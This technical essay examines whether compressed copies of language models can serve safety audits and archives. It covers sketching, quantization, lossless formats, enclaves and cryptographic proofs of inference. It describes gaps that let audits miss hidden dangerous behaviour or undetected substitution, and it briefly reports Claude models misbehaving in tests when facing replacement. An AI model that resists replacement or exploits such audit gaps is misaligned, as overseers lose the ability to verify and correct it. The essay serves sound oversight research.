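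Larsen and colleagues show that even three rows can greatly reduce the variance when the list is uneven. For a list with a single nonzero entry and 512 slots per row, going from one row to three cut the variance more than 200-fold. They prove a new bound for three rows, under which the variance is at most 3‖v‖₁²/s², where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The old bound of ‖v‖²/s also holds. The new bound doesn't help with dense weights. When the weights are normally distributed and there are 24 per slot, it is 46 times looser than the old one.

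### Two bits per weight

A direct comparison with other kinds of compression needs some assumptions. Suppose the original's weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², which is close to how Bingham models them in the LegoLM paper. The original uses 16 bits per weight and the copy is allowed 2, which is 8-fold compression. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the copy's weights and the original's, divided by the sum of the original's squared weights. Setting every weight in the copy to zero gives an error of 100%. If a layer's inputs are independent and have equal variance, its outputs have the same percentage error as its weights.

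A count sketch with 16-bit slots has room for one slot per eight weights. When a weight is read back directly, its estimate includes interference from about eight other weights. Each adds σ² to the variance, so the expected error is about 8σ² per weight, or 800%. Balanced slots with exactly eight weights each, as in STABLE-RPS, would reduce it to 700%. Splitting the same storage into three rows puts 24 weights in each slot. The median of three normal estimates has about 45% of the variance of one, so the error rises to roughly 24 × 0.45, or 1,080%.

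**The best shared value.** Most of this error comes from reading back the sum of the weights instead of their mean. If eight weights, after their signs are applied, must share one value, the sum of squared errors is smallest when that value is their mean. The mean of eight independent weights has a variance of σ²/8, so it accounts for 8 × σ²/8 = σ² of the slot's total of 8σ². The other seven eighths, or 87.5%, is lost. *Sketch to Adapt* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula, (k − 1)/k for k weights per shared value, for changes to a model's weights. Using the mean lowers the error but returns each weight, on average, at an eighth of its true size.

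If the weights are normally distributed, the largest eighth by magnitude lie more than 1.53σ from the mean and account for half of the sum of squares. Pruning the rest therefore leaves an error of about 50%. This doesn't count the space needed to record which weights were kept, which is at least 0.54 bits per weight. If the positions also have to fit in the 2 bits, fewer than a tenth of the weights can be kept and the error rises to about 57%.

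Quantizing to 2 bits limits each weight to one of four values. If the weights are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the best four values are ±0.45σ and ±1.51σ, and rounding each weight to the nearest one gives a mean squared error of about 12% of the variance.

| Use of 2 bits per weight | Error |
| --- | --- |
| One-row count sketch, read back directly | about 800% |
| Best shared value in each slot | 87.5% |
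| Largest eighth of the weights, positions not counted | about 50% |
| Best four-value quantizer | about 12% |

At 2 bits per weight, the theoretical minimum error for any method is 6.25%. Quantization is already close to that, so no sketch could do much better. Hashing would still do much worse with milder sharing. If every two weights shared a 4-bit value, storage would also be 2 bits per weight, but the error would be just over 50%. Replacing two unrelated weights with their average loses half of their total squared magnitude, however precisely the average is stored.

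### Why sharing did well when training came afterwards

These figures are consistent with the experiments in which weight sharing beat pruning, because those experiments did not require the method to reproduce a particular set of weights. With one stored value per eight connections, the possible weight matrices form a space with an eighth of the usual number of dimensions. Training from scratch can settle on any good network in that space, and the results for HashedNets and STABLE-RPS show that good ones exist. A finished model is one particular point, reached by training that did not take the hash function into account. A random space with an eighth of the dimensions captures, on average, an eighth of that point's squared length, which is the 12.5% that the best shared values keep. Keeping a random eighth of the weights would preserve just as much on average.

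Pruning gains from the change in timing. Before training nobody knows which weights will be large, and afterwards anyone can sort them.

*Comfetch* (Rabbani, Feng and colleagues, 2021) is an intermediate case from federated learning, in which many devices train one model on data that stays on each device. A server holds the full weights. In every round, it makes a count sketch of each layer and sends the sketches to devices that are too small for the whole network. Each device runs the sketched network on its own data and returns a gradient for the sketched weights, which the server maps back onto the full weights. A single sketch per layer, with no median, preserved performance up to a compression factor of 4. By the calculation above, such a sketch has an error of about 400% on independent weights, and a network trained without it would probably stop working. *Comfetch* applied the sketch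 throughout training, so the weights could adapt to it.

### What tensor sketching guarantees

In *Deep Neural Network Approximation using Tensor Sketching*, Kasiviswanathan, Narodytska and Jin (2017) prove a guarantee about the outputs of a sketched layer. For a layer that computes Wx + b, where W has d rows, they draw a random matrix U with k rows whose entries are all +1/√k or −1/√k. The file stores the smaller matrix UW in place of W, and the compressed model computes Uᵀ(UW)x + b. They also sketch W from the other side and average several sketches. The expected value of UᵀU is the identity, so for any fixed input x the expected output equals the original layer's output. The expected squared error is at most 2d/k times the squared length of Wx.

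With 4,096 rows and a compression factor of 8, k is 512 and the bound is 16 times the squared length of the correct result. The actual expectation is about 8 times that squared length, or 800%, the same as for the count sketch.

The guarantee holds "for any fixed input", which means that the input is chosen before the random matrix. In an audit, the matrix U is already fixed, so the copy makes the same errors every time it runs, and people then look for inputs on which it behaves badly. If the sketch is on the input side, the copy computes (WUᵀ)Ux + b, and with 4,096 inputs and 512 rows there is a 3,584-dimensional space of inputs for which Ux is zero. For all of these inputs the layer outputs b, regardless of W. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because for each of these inputs most other choices of U would have worked well. The count sketch has a related weakness. According to *On the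 Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (2022), when someone chooses each new list to sketch after seeing earlier estimates, the median's guarantee holds only for a number of lists proportional to the size of the sketch. The all-inputs theorem of Lin, Song and Yang avoids the ordering problem within its subspace, but it requires impossibly large sketches.

The guarantee also covers only one layer at a time. Suppose the correct value going into a ReLU is 0 and the sketch gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average going in is right, but ReLU turns −1 into 0, so the average coming out is 0.5 instead of 0. Errors like this then pass through every later layer.

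Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used the theorem to justify a small architecture, which they trained directly on images instead of copying a trained network. In most cases, its accuracy was between 2 points below and 4 points above the full network's. They could shrink the network to about 15% of its parameters, a size at which the competing methods failed to train. Their method is therefore another way to build a new small network, and it has the same limits as evidence about an existing large one.

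### Sketching a language model

In *UltraSketchLLM* (2025, revised June 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues made the most direct attempt to sketch a recent language model. They first measured how much damage an ordinary sketch does. They took Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and sketched one layer at a time to an eighth of its size, leaving the others intact. They measured the damage using perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to guessing evenly among ten tokens.

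Sketching a single layer raised the model's perplexity from 10.3 to between 10.9 and 5,950.5, depending on the layer. Sketching attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, did less damage than sketching feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Sketching the early feed-forward layers did the most damage. For their simple sketch, Zou and colleagues cite the count-min sketch, which adds values without random signs and suits counts that are never negative, so some of the damage may be due to a poor choice of sketch. They also found that sketching left 15.29% of the weights unchanged, compared with 3.95% for quantization, but did more harm because the weights it changed were more often far too large, far too small or of the wrong sign.

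#### The AbsMaxMin rule

Their replacement avoids making weights too large. It has several rows of slots, each row with its own hash function. When several weights hash to one slot, the slot keeps only the one closest to zero. To read a weight back, the software looks up its slot in each row and takes the largest value.

Suppose the weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and each slot keeps whichever of its weights is smallest in size. In the first row, 0.9 shares a slot with 0.1, and −0.5 shares with 0.4, so the slots keep 0.1 and 0.4. In the second row, 0.9 shares with 0.4, and −0.5 with 0.1, so they keep 0.4 and 0.1. Reading back takes the larger of each weight's two slots, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4. The two small weights are exact, the largest has shrunk by more than half, and the second has the wrong sign. No weight comes back larger in size than it went in, which Zou and colleagues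 want because turning a small weight into a large one usually does more harm than the reverse. A real sketch has far fewer slots than weights.

However, AbsMaxMin keeps very little of the original weights. On the independent normal weights used above, with one row and eight weights per slot, its error is about 103%, slightly worse than setting every weight to zero. The weights it preserves exactly are the smallest in their slots, and they contribute almost nothing to the sum of squares. AbsMaxMin is still much safer than reading a count sketch back directly, but the compressed model's quality has to come from something else.

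#### Space by importance

Zou and colleagues give more of the sketch's slots to the weights that matter more. For each input j of a layer, they average the squared activation a_j² over sample text, and they divide the slots in proportion to these averages. This is sensible on typical text, since an error in a weight does no harm when its input is zero.

For rare behaviour the same rule is a liability. Suppose one input is always about 1, while another is 0 except on one token in 100,000, where it is 10. Their average squares are 1 and 0.001, so the second gets a thousandth of the space. If that input happens to signal a request for a nerve agent, the copy will be at its least accurate exactly where the auditor is looking. If no such request appears in the sample text, the input's average is zero and the rule gives it no space at all. (The example is invented, but the arithmetic is the method's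 own.)

#### Fine-tuning

The rest of the quality comes from fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model. The software keeps every weight at full size. At each step it sketches the weights, reads them back, runs the network with the degraded values and computes the gradient. It then applies the gradient to the full-size weights as if the sketching had not happened. This is called a straight-through estimator. The hash functions stay fixed, but a different weight can end up in a slot as the weights change. Fine-tuning this way requires the full-size weights, so an auditor who has only a sketch cannot do it.

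Zou and colleagues fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of up to 512 tokens. They also stored each slot in 4 bits. With one slot for every eight original weights, this comes to 0.5 bits per weight, a compression factor of 32.

They summarize quality as perplexity times bits per weight, and report values up to 26 times lower than for the original models. Because bits per weight fell by a factor of 32, perplexity at 0.5 bits was at least 23% higher than in the original models. The true loss is probably larger, because they trained on WikiText before measuring perplexity on its test set, and fine-tuning on the same kind of text would normally have improved an uncompressed model as well.

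The tests used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They covered WikiText perplexity, three multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning (HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande), adaptation to Yelp reviews, memory use and speed. They did not cover refusals, harmful requests, jailbreaks or any other safety behaviour, or measure how often the copy's answers matched the original's.

### Choosing which weights share a value

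A hash function groups weights regardless of their values. Grouping similar weights together loses far less accuracy when the weights in each group share a value, but it requires storing an index for every weight to record its group, which hashing does not need.

In LegoLM, Bingham pools all the weights of a model and uses K-means clustering to find K representative values, chosen to keep the squared distances from the weights to their nearest values small. Each weight is then replaced by an index into the list of K values, except, crucially, the 1% of weights furthest from any of these values, which stay unchanged. The table shows how this affects Mistral-7B, whose perplexity on WikiText-2 is 5.01 before compression.

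| Shared values | Kept exactly | Bits per weight | Change in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 1% | 7.3 | +0.03% |
| 128 | none | 7.0 | +1,134,279% |
| 8 | 1% | 3.3 | +14.24% |
| 8 | none | 3.0 | +261,205% |

Bingham states compression factors against 32-bit storage, so the 9.74 reported for the third row is about 4.9 against the usual 16 bits.

Bingham attributes the collapse to a few extreme weights that lie beyond the outermost shared value, with errors that build up from layer to layer. The theory assumes normally distributed weights, but with 128 shared values such weights would give an error of about 0.02%, too small to cause this collapse, so Mistral-7B must contain some weights far larger than a normal distribution allows. The four-way comparison above is therefore a fair guide to most of a model's weights but a poor one to its outliers. Adding the 1% rule to ordinary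 layer-by-layer clustering worked almost as well (+0.05%), so keeping the outliers exact matters much more than how the other weights share values.

The damage also depends heavily on the size of the model. With 128 values and no exceptions, perplexity rose by 23% in GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, and by 80% in GPT-2 medium, which has 354 million. Testing full sharing only on the small model would have greatly underestimated the damage to the medium one.

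LegoLM uses no sample text, which is an advantage for an auditor because the compression cannot be biased towards the behaviour that a particular sample exercises. But the evidence for its quality is again perplexity and two ordinary benchmarks, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, the second of which tests prediction of a passage's last word. With eight values and 1% kept, the HellaSwag score fell from 81.0% to 78.6% and the LAMBADA score from 75.9% to 72.1%.

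#### What "sketch" means in SketchTune

SketchTune, the method in *Sketch to Adapt*, is quantization with learned values, in the terms used here. Zhang and colleagues give each row of a weight matrix, or each section of a row, its own list of 4, 8 or 16 shared values, and every weight gets a 2-, 3- or 4-bit index into that list. They call the list the sketch, which is misleading for readers who know the count sketch, because no hash function assigns the weights. The software picks the values by clustering, with extra emphasis on weights that strongly affect the layer's output. It then assigns weights one at a time, adjusting those still waiting to make up for the error so far. Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoid random methods because these can corrupt what the model learned in training.

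They do use random hashing in their mathematical analysis of how well shared values can represent a change to the weights. There, the STABLE-RPS mapping replaces the learned one.

With 16 values per list and four lists per row, Llama-3-8B's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 6.14 to 6.52 before any fine-tuning. It rose to 7.73 with 8 values and to 28.52 with 4. The gap between these results and UltraSketchLLM's single-layer damage shows how much it helps to examine the weights before compressing them. SketchTune's results are not evidence that hashed sketches preserve a language model.

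SketchTune is mainly meant to adapt a model to a new task by training the shared values. On seven sets of mathematics problems, a 4-bit Llama-3-8B trained this way averaged 79.9%, against 77.7% for ordinary full fine-tuning. But the trained file is a new model, and in Llama-2-7B with four lists per row, changing one trained value changes at least 64 weights on average.

### What repair training restores

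Fine-tuning reduces the loss on its training data. If an error in the weights does not affect that loss, its gradient is zero and provides no correction. In a network with shared values, training can make such an error larger.

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 2, and compression makes both weights share the value 2.5, so each is off by 0.5. In the repair data, the second input is always zero. Training therefore moves the shared value to 3, which makes the unit perfect on that data. But the second weight is now off by 1, up from 0.5. A test on similar data would show a complete recovery, even though an unusual prompt that activates the second input would get a worse response than before the repair.

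UltraSketchLLM relaxes this by letting different weights take a slot, but some evidence suggests that its repair is still specific to the text it was trained on. To move a repaired model from Wikipedia to Yelp reviews, Zou and colleagues had to retrain the early feed-forward layers, which they say need tuning for each dataset. Keeping the attention layers and later feed-forward layers frozen raised perplexity by less than 4%, and adapting the model took far fewer steps than starting afresh. Much of the repair therefore carried over, but Wikipedia articles and Yelp reviews are far more similar to each other than either is to a jailbreak.

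SketchTune may show a milder form of the same dependence. It chooses its shared values using 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. The table shows how many times higher perplexity became with four values per list, before any fine-tuning, on C4 and two other collections, including Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text.

| Model | C4 | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
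| Llama-7B | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama-13B | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Performance on C4 fell least in three of the four models, and in the fourth its drop was within about 1% of the smallest. Performance on web text may simply be easier to preserve. Repeating the experiment with a sample from Penn Treebank would settle whether it is, but nobody seems to have done so.

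The training target is another problem. UltraSketchLLM's fine-tuning trains the copy to predict Wikipedia text, not to match the original's predictions. Even on the repair data, the copy can therefore improve by moving away from the original. This is harmless for a company that wants a small, capable model, but an auditor wants the copy to make the original's mistakes. The original's output probabilities would be a better target, though training on them would also cover only the prompts that someone includes.

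If compression has damaged the weights behind a model's refusals, fine-tuning on WikiText could restore fluent prose and correct facts but leave the refusals broken, because Wikipedia articles contain no conversations in which an assistant declines a dangerous request. It could also leave a hidden dangerous behaviour broken, which would make the copy look safer than the original. Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data would not solve this, because the copy might then refuse requests that the original would have answered.

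If a repaired copy scores well on texts similar to those used to make it, that is weak evidence of how it behaves on anything else. An auditor who receives such a copy should therefore ask which texts were used at every stage, including choosing the shared values, allocating space and fine-tuning.

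## What hashing saves in storage, memory and computation

A sketch at half a bit per weight is by far the smallest copy described so far. But an auditor also needs memory to run the model and computation to process each token, and hashing reduces these much less than it reduces the file size.

### A trillion weights on disk

The table below gives the size of a trillion-weight model in several formats and the cost of storing one copy for a year. The costs assume Amazon's long-standing US list prices, about 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month for standard storage and 0.1 cents for its cheapest archive service, which takes hours to return a file and charges extra for doing so. The 5.5-bit row represents the range in which a quantized copy starts to match its original closely.

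| Format | Bits per weight | Size | Standard storage, per year | Archive service, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 16 | 2 TB | $552 | $24 |
| Lossless compression | 10.9 | 1.36 TB | $375 | $16 |
| Quantized | 5.5 | 688 GB | $190 | $8 |
| Quantized | 4 | 500 GB | $138 | $6 |
| Sketch | 0.5 | 63 GB | $17 | $1 |

Storing the sketch instead of the original saves $535 a year in standard storage or $23 a year in the archive. Storing it instead of the lossless file saves $358 a year in standard storage or $15 in the archive.

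Testing a model can cost more than storing it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of 12 cents per 100,000 tokens to run safety benchmarks on a model with 8 billion weights, using a rented GPU. An auditor would need about a million responses to see ten cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses. At 500 tokens each, those responses would cost $600, excluding the auditor's salary. That is more than the cost of storing the trillion-weight model for a year, and the same search on the larger model would cost many times as much.

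### What lossless compression removes

Most developers train language models in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The exponent records the power of two at or just below a number's absolute value, and the mantissa records where the value lies between that power and the next. For example, 0.02 is 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its exponent stands for −6 and its mantissa for the 0.28. Every weight between 0.0156 and 0.0312 has the same exponent.

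Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that recent language models use only about 40 of them. *ZIPSERV* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the three most common exponents account for more than 67% of the weights in the models it examined, and the seven most common for more than 95%.

The information in the exponent is its entropy, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of weights with a given exponent. This is the smallest average number of bits that any code can achieve if it treats the exponents as independent. Fan and colleagues measured an entropy between 2.57 and 2.74 bits. The sign and mantissa use nearly all of their eight bits, so a BF16 weight carries about 10.6 bits of information, and the best possible compression factor is about 1.51.

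Huffman coding gets close to this limit by giving common values short codes. Suppose four exponents have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A fixed-length code needs two bits for each, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 need 1.75 bits on average. No code is the beginning of another, so software can read a string of them without separators.

BF16 weights can be compressed losslessly because the format can represent numbers from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, while the weights in a layer mostly lie within a few powers of two. The saving has little to do with what the network has learned. If the weights were random draws from a normal distribution, their exponents would have an entropy of about 2.5 bits, almost the same as in trained models. A more sophisticated lossless method is therefore unlikely to save much more.

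DFloat11, a format by Zhang, Sui and colleagues, reduces Llama-3.1-405B from 811.71 GB to 551.22 GB, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. The software restores the weights for one block of layers at a time, runs the block and discards the restored weights. Because the multiplication uses the original weight values, the outputs are bit-for-bit identical to the uncompressed model's.

Huffman codes are awkward for GPUs because the codes vary in length and thousands of threads need to start reading in different places. Fan and colleagues use a fixed 3-bit code for the exponent instead. Seven of its eight values stand for seven consecutive exponents, which cover 97.1% of the weights on average, and the eighth marks a weight stored in full. Most weights therefore take 11 bits and the rest take 19, for an average of 11.2, or 30% below BF16. Their system generated text 1.22 times as fast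 on average as vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Smaller weights speed up generation because producing one token at a time is mostly limited by how fast weights can be read from memory.

#### Models released in fewer bits

Lossless compression saves less when the released weights already use few bits. An 8-bit floating-point weight typically has a 4-bit exponent, which leaves less unused range to remove. *To Compress or Not?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports size reductions of 9.8% to 14.8% on 8-bit language models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, shrank from 623 GB to 530 GB.

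Lossless compression can save little on 4-bit weights. If the weights are normally distributed and each group of 32 shares a scale, each 4-bit code carries about 3.7 bits of information. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, has about a trillion weights and stores most of them in 4 bits, so the file is about 600 GB. The 4-bit file is the original for a model like this, so a 0.5-bit sketch would be about 8 times smaller than the original, compared with 32 times smaller than BF16 weights.

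### Storing related models as differences

Developers and model hubs usually keep a base model along with many fine-tuned versions, most of whose weights are close to the base model's. *ZipLLM* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) takes advantage of this by comparing the bits of each fine-tuned model with those of its base. The XOR operation returns 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. If a base weight begins 00111100 and the tuned one begins 00111110, the XOR is 00000010. Across a whole model the result is mostly zeros, which compress well, and applying XOR to the base and this result recovers the tuned model exactly.

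ZipLLM also stores identical matrices only once. Systems of this kind usually find duplicates by comparing cryptographic hashes, so hashing helps save space here without losing any information. The two techniques together cut storage by 54%. A saving of this size is useful for Hugging Face, the largest public hub, which holds tens of petabytes of language models.

The drawback for an archive is that losing or damaging the base file makes every fine-tuned version stored as a difference from it unreadable. The archive therefore needs extra copies of the base.

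### Memory while the model runs

Hashing reduces a model's file size more than its memory use. UltraSketchLLM compresses the weights 32-fold, but Zou and colleagues measured at most a 6.93-fold reduction in peak memory.

Most of the difference comes from having to rebuild weights before using them. UltraSketchLLM keeps all the sketches in memory, restores one layer to full size, runs it and frees the space. Peak memory is therefore the total size of the sketches plus the largest layer at full size. In a model with 32 equal layers, the sketches and the restored layer would each take up 1/32 of the original size, a 16-fold reduction overall. The rest of the shortfall presumably comes from memory that this formula leaves out, such as activations and any parts of the model that were not sketched. A model quantized to 2 bits takes up an eighth of its original size, so it would save a similar amount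 of memory.

Rebuilding the weights also takes arithmetic. Zou and colleagues do it with a matrix multiplication because GPUs are fast at those. With weights in groups of 512 and 65 slots per group, this takes 65 multiplications per weight, as much work as passing 65 tokens through the layer. (Their own estimate, an eighth of a multiplication per weight, leaves out the group size.) They report almost no delay in the time to the first token, when the model is reading the prompt and one rebuild serves all of the prompt's tokens. When the model then writes its answer one token at a time, it has to rebuild every layer for each token, unless it is handling many requests at once.

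### The number of multiplications

Basic weight sharing saves no arithmetic. The layer in the worked example above has sixteen connections and four stored values, but it still needs sixteen multiplications. The software also has to look up the stored value for each connection, so hashed networks generally run slower than ordinary ones.

Desai and colleagues timed ROAST, which shares rectangular tiles of weights, against HashedNets and ordinary multiplication. The table gives times in milliseconds for a batch of 512 inputs on an Nvidia A100 GPU. The ranges cover shared weight tables from 4 MB to 512 MB.

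| Rows and columns in the matrix | Ordinary | ROAST | HashedNets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.31–0.33 |
| 4,096 | 0.22 | 0.44–0.48 | 2.0–10.6 |
| 20,480 | 3.91 | 4.83–4.95 | 35–272 |

Averaged over all the matrix sizes tested, ROAST was up to 45 times faster than HashedNets and 1.34 times slower than ordinary multiplication. The largest matrices dominate that average. At 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in language models, ROAST took about twice as long as uncompressed multiplication.

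A small table can still save energy. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that fetching a number from main memory takes 128 times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip. If compression makes a whole model fit on the chip, this saving could matter more than the number of multiplications. But a large language model is far too big to fit, even at half a bit per weight.

#### Sharing weights within one output

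*SS1* (Saedi, Desai and colleagues, 2024) reduces the arithmetic by letting connections share a value only if they lead to the same output. In the earlier example, output 2 uses the stored value w₁ for input 1, with a minus sign, and for input 4, with a plus sign. Its contribution is −w₁a₁ + w₁a₄, which equals w₁ × (a₄ − a₁), so one multiplication replaces two. Such pairs are rare in an ordinary hashed network, where connections that share a value usually lead to different outputs. With a compression factor of 8, each output in SS1 needs an eighth of the multiplications, plus some additions and subtractions, which take little computation.

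To suit GPUs, SS1 uses the same hash functions for a whole block of outputs, so the software combines the inputs only once per block. This matters to an auditor because the layer can lose information about its input. For example, if a₁ and a₄ always enter as a₄ − a₁, raising both by the same amount changes no output in the block.

Saedi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch. The uncompressed model took 160 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 and had a perplexity of 20.43. Compressing selected layers 8-fold with SS1 reduced the time to about 145 milliseconds and raised perplexity slightly, to 20.68. ROAST at the same compression took 222 milliseconds and had a perplexity of 20.94. SS1 sped up larger models more, to as much as about 1.3 times the original speed, but the gains were marginal beyond 8-fold compression.

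Applying SS1 to a finished model gave worse results. Converting selected layers of Llama-3-8B without retraining cut the model from 8 billion weights to 6 billion and made it 1.11 times faster, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 65.05% to 61.26%. Lossless compression reduces another 8-billion-weight Llama model from 16.06 GB to 11.23 GB, a larger saving, without changing any of its answers.

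### Tests inside secure hardware

Some audits can only use a model that fits into a limited space. A developer may not want to hand its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may not want the developer to see the test questions. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, addresses both concerns. It is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts its memory and signs a statement of which software and data it loaded. Both parties send it encrypted files, and only the result comes out.

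Schnabl and colleagues built such a system on Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran on CPUs without GPUs. Because memory was limited, they used a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The 16-bit model on a GPU produced 202 tokens per second and cost 12 cents per 100,000, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. (The figure of 21.7 in the paper's introduction compares the GPU with a CPU outside an enclave.) At these prices, the million-response search above would cost $29,000 in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about 5-fold on GPUs that support enclaves.

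They also compared the 4-bit copy with the 16-bit original on 500 prompts per benchmark. The copy scored 51.4% on MMLU and the original 58.9%, though the two also differed in how much text they could take in at once. On a test of toxic responses, the copy's rate was 2.4% (about 12 responses) and the original's was 2.6% (about 13). The same 4-bit model scored 1.7% and 2.0% in two runs outside the enclave, so this test was too small to reveal anything but a large change in safety.

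In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, an enclave can also make the compressed copy itself. It loads the original model, quantizes it and signs a statement containing the cryptographic hashes of both files, which proves which model the copy came from. They suggest that a developer could then deploy the full model and present the audit of the copy as a valid approximation, but the signature is not evidence that the two models behave alike.

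Very small copies are most useful in enclaves, where the main constraint is memory, which depends on the number of stored values. A trillion weights at 0.5 bits take 63 GB and would fit on one 80 GB GPU, whereas the 4-bit version would need at least seven. However, if the model has 60 equal layers, rebuilding one layer at 16 bits takes another 33 GB, so the software would have to work on smaller pieces. Nvidia has also begun to support enclaves that span several GPUs, which eases the memory constraint. An auditor with enough protected memory can test the original model and doesn't need the sketch.

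### Cryptographic proofs of what a model did

A cryptographic proof can show that a response came from a particular model without relying on secure hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to one set of weights. For each response, the developer computes a proof that those weights produced the text, and anyone with the commitment can check the proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents one such system, FlashProve, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the idea to audits. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the evaluation, so it cannot swap in a better-behaved model once it knows the test.

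Proof times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) lists earlier systems that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, or 803 seconds for one pass through a model with 13 billion. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its overhead at 71 to 93 times, relative to an ordinary deployment reading the same text.

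#### Whether fewer stored values would help

Proving time depends on both the arithmetic and the number of stored weights. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for one sequence and 253 for four. If the total is a fixed time plus an equal time per sequence, the fixed time is 39 seconds and each sequence adds 53.5. The fixed time probably includes much of the work on the weights, which all four sequences share.

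A second comparison supports this. Qwen3-30B-A3B stores about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all its weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore does roughly a tenth of the arithmetic with its weights, but Sable takes about 70% as long to prove 4,096 tokens from it (84.7 seconds, against 121.8 for Qwen3-32B).

Hashing might therefore somewhat reduce the computation needed for proofs, since there would be fewer values to commit to. But the proof would also have to show that every connection used the right slot, and the multiplications would remain. SS1 looks more promising because it reduces both the stored values and the multiplications. None of the systems described here has been tried on a hashed model.

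FlashProve-Next instead saves work by proving only a random sample of the computation, so the amount of work depends on how many pieces of the weight matrices the sample uses. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples include at least one wrong piece with probability 1 − (1 − σ)^k. With the default settings, a provider can get up to half of the computation wrong without much risk of detection. These settings are enough to catch a provider that secretly serves a quantized model, because quantizing all the large multiplications made at least 68% of the computation wrong in Song's measurements.

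#### Proofs about a copy

These proofs also have a fidelity problem, because Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. They do this because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, and ordinary floating-point results vary slightly with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order in which numbers are added. On WikiText-2, Sable's version of a BF16 model chose a different top token at 13.7% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's choices differ at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text.

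The proof covers the actual product only if the developer serves the whole-number version to its customers. If the developer keeps serving the BF16 model, an auditor has to ask the same questions about the whole-number version as about any other compressed copy.

Proving every response in a search for rare behaviour would also be expensive. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for a million responses from a 32-billion-weight model would cost $64,000. An auditor who finds a dangerous response through ordinary testing needs a proof of only that response. To show that a million responses contained no failures, the developer would have to prove all of them, or prove a random sample chosen by the auditor, which would leave some uncertainty.

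### Keeping retired models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons were that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The promise does not give outside auditors access to the weights, and it does not settle what happens to the weights if the company closes.

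Anyone can preserve a model whose weights are public. If the developer also publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, an auditor can later check that a copy from an unknown source is genuine.

Exact weights do not guarantee exact behaviour, which is one objection to keeping an exact copy to answer unforeseen questions. The same BF16 weights can produce different outputs on different hardware, and one different token can change all the text after it. An archive therefore also needs the tokenizer, the system prompts and the software that ran the model. Changing some of the lowest bits of the weights probably affects the output no more than changing the GPU.

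But nobody can confirm that a lossy copy's errors will stay that small on prompts not yet written, whereas one hash comparison is enough to check an exact copy. In archive storage, the lossless file for a trillion weights costs about $15 a year more than a sketch, which is too small a saving to justify the uncertainty.

A developer that wants to keep a thousand checkpoints from throughout training, at 2 TB each, would pay about $24,000 a year in the archive service or about half a million dollars a year in standard storage. Storing only the differences between neighbouring checkpoints might reduce this without losing any data. However, ZipLLM's 54% saving comes from fine-tuned models and may not apply to checkpoints from early training, when the weights change quickly.

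Security is a stronger objection, because a thief could steal any additional copy of the weights. A sketch too poor to run would be safer to keep but of little use for testing behaviour. A copy good enough for an auditor to learn what the original could do would be nearly as valuable to a thief, so it would need much the same protection.

The archive also has to contain the version that customers used. If they used a 4-bit model, even a perfect copy of the 16-bit weights is only a stand-in for it. The developer can store both files, or store the 16-bit file with the exact quantization software and settings and a cryptographic hash of the 4-bit file. With the second option, a later auditor can recreate the 4-bit model and check it against the hash.

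## What fidelity scores say about rare behaviour

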